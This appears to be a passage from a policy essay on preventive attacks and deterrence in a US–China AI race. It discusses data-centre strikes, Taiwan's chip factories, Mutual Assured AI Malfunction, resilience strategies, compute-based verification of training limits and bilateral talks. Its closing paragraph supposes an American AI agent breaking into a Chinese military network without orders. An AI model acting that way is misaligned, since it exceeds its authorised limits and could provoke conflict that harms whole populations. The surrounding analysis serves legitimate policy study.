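Mueller lists many possible targets for a preventive attack: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or pay for them. An attacker could use missiles, malicious software, saboteurs, assassins or threats. The leading state has to protect all of these targets, and protection deters attacks only if they take a lot of resources. An attacker who needs almost no resources to try again has little reason to stop, even if most attempts fail.

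Even a very successful strike on data centres might buy only months. Suppose the leader's total computing power would normally grow by a factor *g* each year, and a strike destroys a fraction *f* of it without affecting the supply of new chips or of places to put them. The leader is back to its earlier level after

ln(1 + *f*) / ln *g*

years. If computing power triples each year, losing half of it costs about four and a half months, and losing 90 per cent costs seven months. The real delay could be longer, because new data centres need buildings, transformers and power lines, which the strike would also have destroyed. But seven months is only as long as the lag that China would be trying to remove.

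### Taiwan

An attacker that wanted a longer delay would have to stop the supply of chips. The company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and nearly all of its best factories are in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade could stop exports without destroying anything, and an invasion might wreck the factories even if China wanted to keep them.

Either would slow American AI much more than bombing a few data centres would, but would do little to put China ahead. The United States would keep its existing machines, and with them its large lead in computing power, and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and China would also lose the foreign chips that its companies buy, rent and smuggle.

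China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than AI, and chips alone would be a poor reason to invade. AI could still affect the timing if Chinese leaders came to think that American weapons would soon make an invasion impossible. Mueller adds that if a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions.

The last resort would be general war, which Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could provoke. The RAND study, which Clark quotes, says leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and also believed they could attack without starting a war just as fatal. The second belief is hard to hold when the enemy has hundreds of nuclear warheads that could survive an attack.

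### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. They say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It works in the following steps:

1. A state learns that a rival's project might soon give it a monopoly on superintelligence.
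2. The state sees a threat to its survival whether the rival controls the AI or loses control of it.
3. It disrupts the project covertly, for example by interfering with a training run.
4. If that fails, it attacks the power supply or the computers openly, and as a last resort bombs the data centres.
5. The rival expects all this, so it doesn't try for a monopoly in the first place.

MAIM depends on the rival noticing in time. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects that it would. Its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China has capable spies and that American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. But it notes that more of the influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government may therefore know a great deal about an American project and still not believe that it matters.

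Good spying also produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any month that a rival's project has become dangerous. If intelligence agencies recognise a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time but raise the alarm about a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, only about one alarm in 12 will be genuine.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, doubts that there is an obvious point at which to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one such point, an "intelligence recursion", which is the moment when a project hands AI research over to AI. But AI's part in research at companies such as Anthropic has grown gradually, so this otherwise sensible line isn't sharp, and no particular day stands out as the one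 on which China should have acted.

The number of targets is another problem. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM can reply that an attacker needs to disable only the few largest sites, and can disable some of them by attacking the power grid. This reply is reasonable as long as the most ambitious training runs need enormous data centres. But if a project could continue from any one of ten sites, and an attacker had an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each, the attacker would stop the project only about 11 per cent of the time. A leading state that feared sabotage would therefore have a strong reason to spread its project across many sites.

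Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. That deterrence was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to strike first. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the rival would have to act early and on doubtful evidence. He and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

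The leader might not be able to deter an attack on its data centres by threatening to destroy the attacker's in return. Mueller observes that a state that is behind could be happy to lose its own AI projects if the leader lost more valuable ones. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which would be less credible and more likely to start a war.

To reduce the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on how they would respond to each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities so that strikes kill fewer people, and allow some inspection so that ordinary AI work doesn't look like a bid for dominance. These precautions are useful, but a government willing to accept them all might be close to accepting a limit on AI itself.

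MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a policy. China might well sabotage an American project that it thought would disarm it, and American planners should expect that. But that doesn't mean both countries would be safer if they made the threat official. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks a moment of decisive advantage is near.

### Making an attack pointless

Mueller divides the ways of preventing an attack into protection, threats and reassurance. Protection costs money immediately and may slow AI work. Threats are cheaper, because the United States already has the armed forces to carry them out, but they don't deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. Reassurance can include sharing technology or deliberately leaving data centres open to attack, though a country can't do the latter and also protect them fully. Mueller particularly likes tools for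 identifying a secret attacker, which don't threaten anyone.

He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This would require almost no sacrifice, but he admits that the US government has less influence over such beliefs than AI companies, which have strong reasons to encourage investors. An American executive who predicts that China's army will soon be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen gives Beijing a reason to consider a preventive attack, whether or not the prediction is right.

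In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy based mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop defences that could keep up with a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

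Mazarr proposes something close to this, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society as a whole, including power grids and hospitals.

Resilience makes sense if AI improves gradually, because each side has time to answer the other's new weapons. It also reduces the benefit of a surprise attack. But a leader that protects its AI programme while continuing at full speed takes away its rival's ability to stop it and offers no limits on the programme in return. The protective work would take years, and the rival may see it as a sign that its chance to act is ending. Resilience also does nothing to slow a project that its own developers might lose control of.

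### Restraint that the other side can check

A negotiated limit could deal with both problems if each country could verify that the other was keeping to it. Training runs are the easiest thing to limit, because they need a lot of hardware for a long time. The number of operations in a run is

*n* × *s* × *h* × *t*,

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's speed in operations per second, *h* is the share of that speed that the run achieves, and *t* is the time in seconds. A hundred thousand chips with a speed of 10¹⁵, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who counts the chips therefore knows the largest run a site could complete in that time, without seeing the model or its training data. Satellites can help to find sites that a country hasn't declared, since a data centre of this size uses as much electricity as a small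 city.

If a country hid a tenth of its chips, the same training run would take 900 days, which is slow enough to make small-scale cheating unattractive at first. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, after about two years the hidden chips could produce a model in 90 days as good as the one the full set can produce in that time now. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or start inspecting research, where each side has the most secrets to lose. This seems to be the strongest objection to a verified limit, and it gets stronger the longer the agreement lasts.

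Someone would also have to enforce the limit. Brundage suggests that the countries complying with it use tariffs, financial sanctions and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He considers this importantly different from MAIM because a country would know in advance which standard it had to break before others acted. That answers part of the objection about unclear thresholds, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be just as dangerous under a treaty.

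The forum essay *towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a single shared AI programme under multilateral oversight. Its members would have no rival to race against, but they would have to trust whoever ran the programme with a decisive advantage that they didn't trust each other to have.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are a long way from any of this. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their agreement that November on human control of nuclear weapons included no way to verify compliance. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The plan was to hold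 the next exchange by November.

An incident channel could be useful well before any limit on AI is in place. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network without orders, Washington could use the channel to explain this before Beijing decided how to respond, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.
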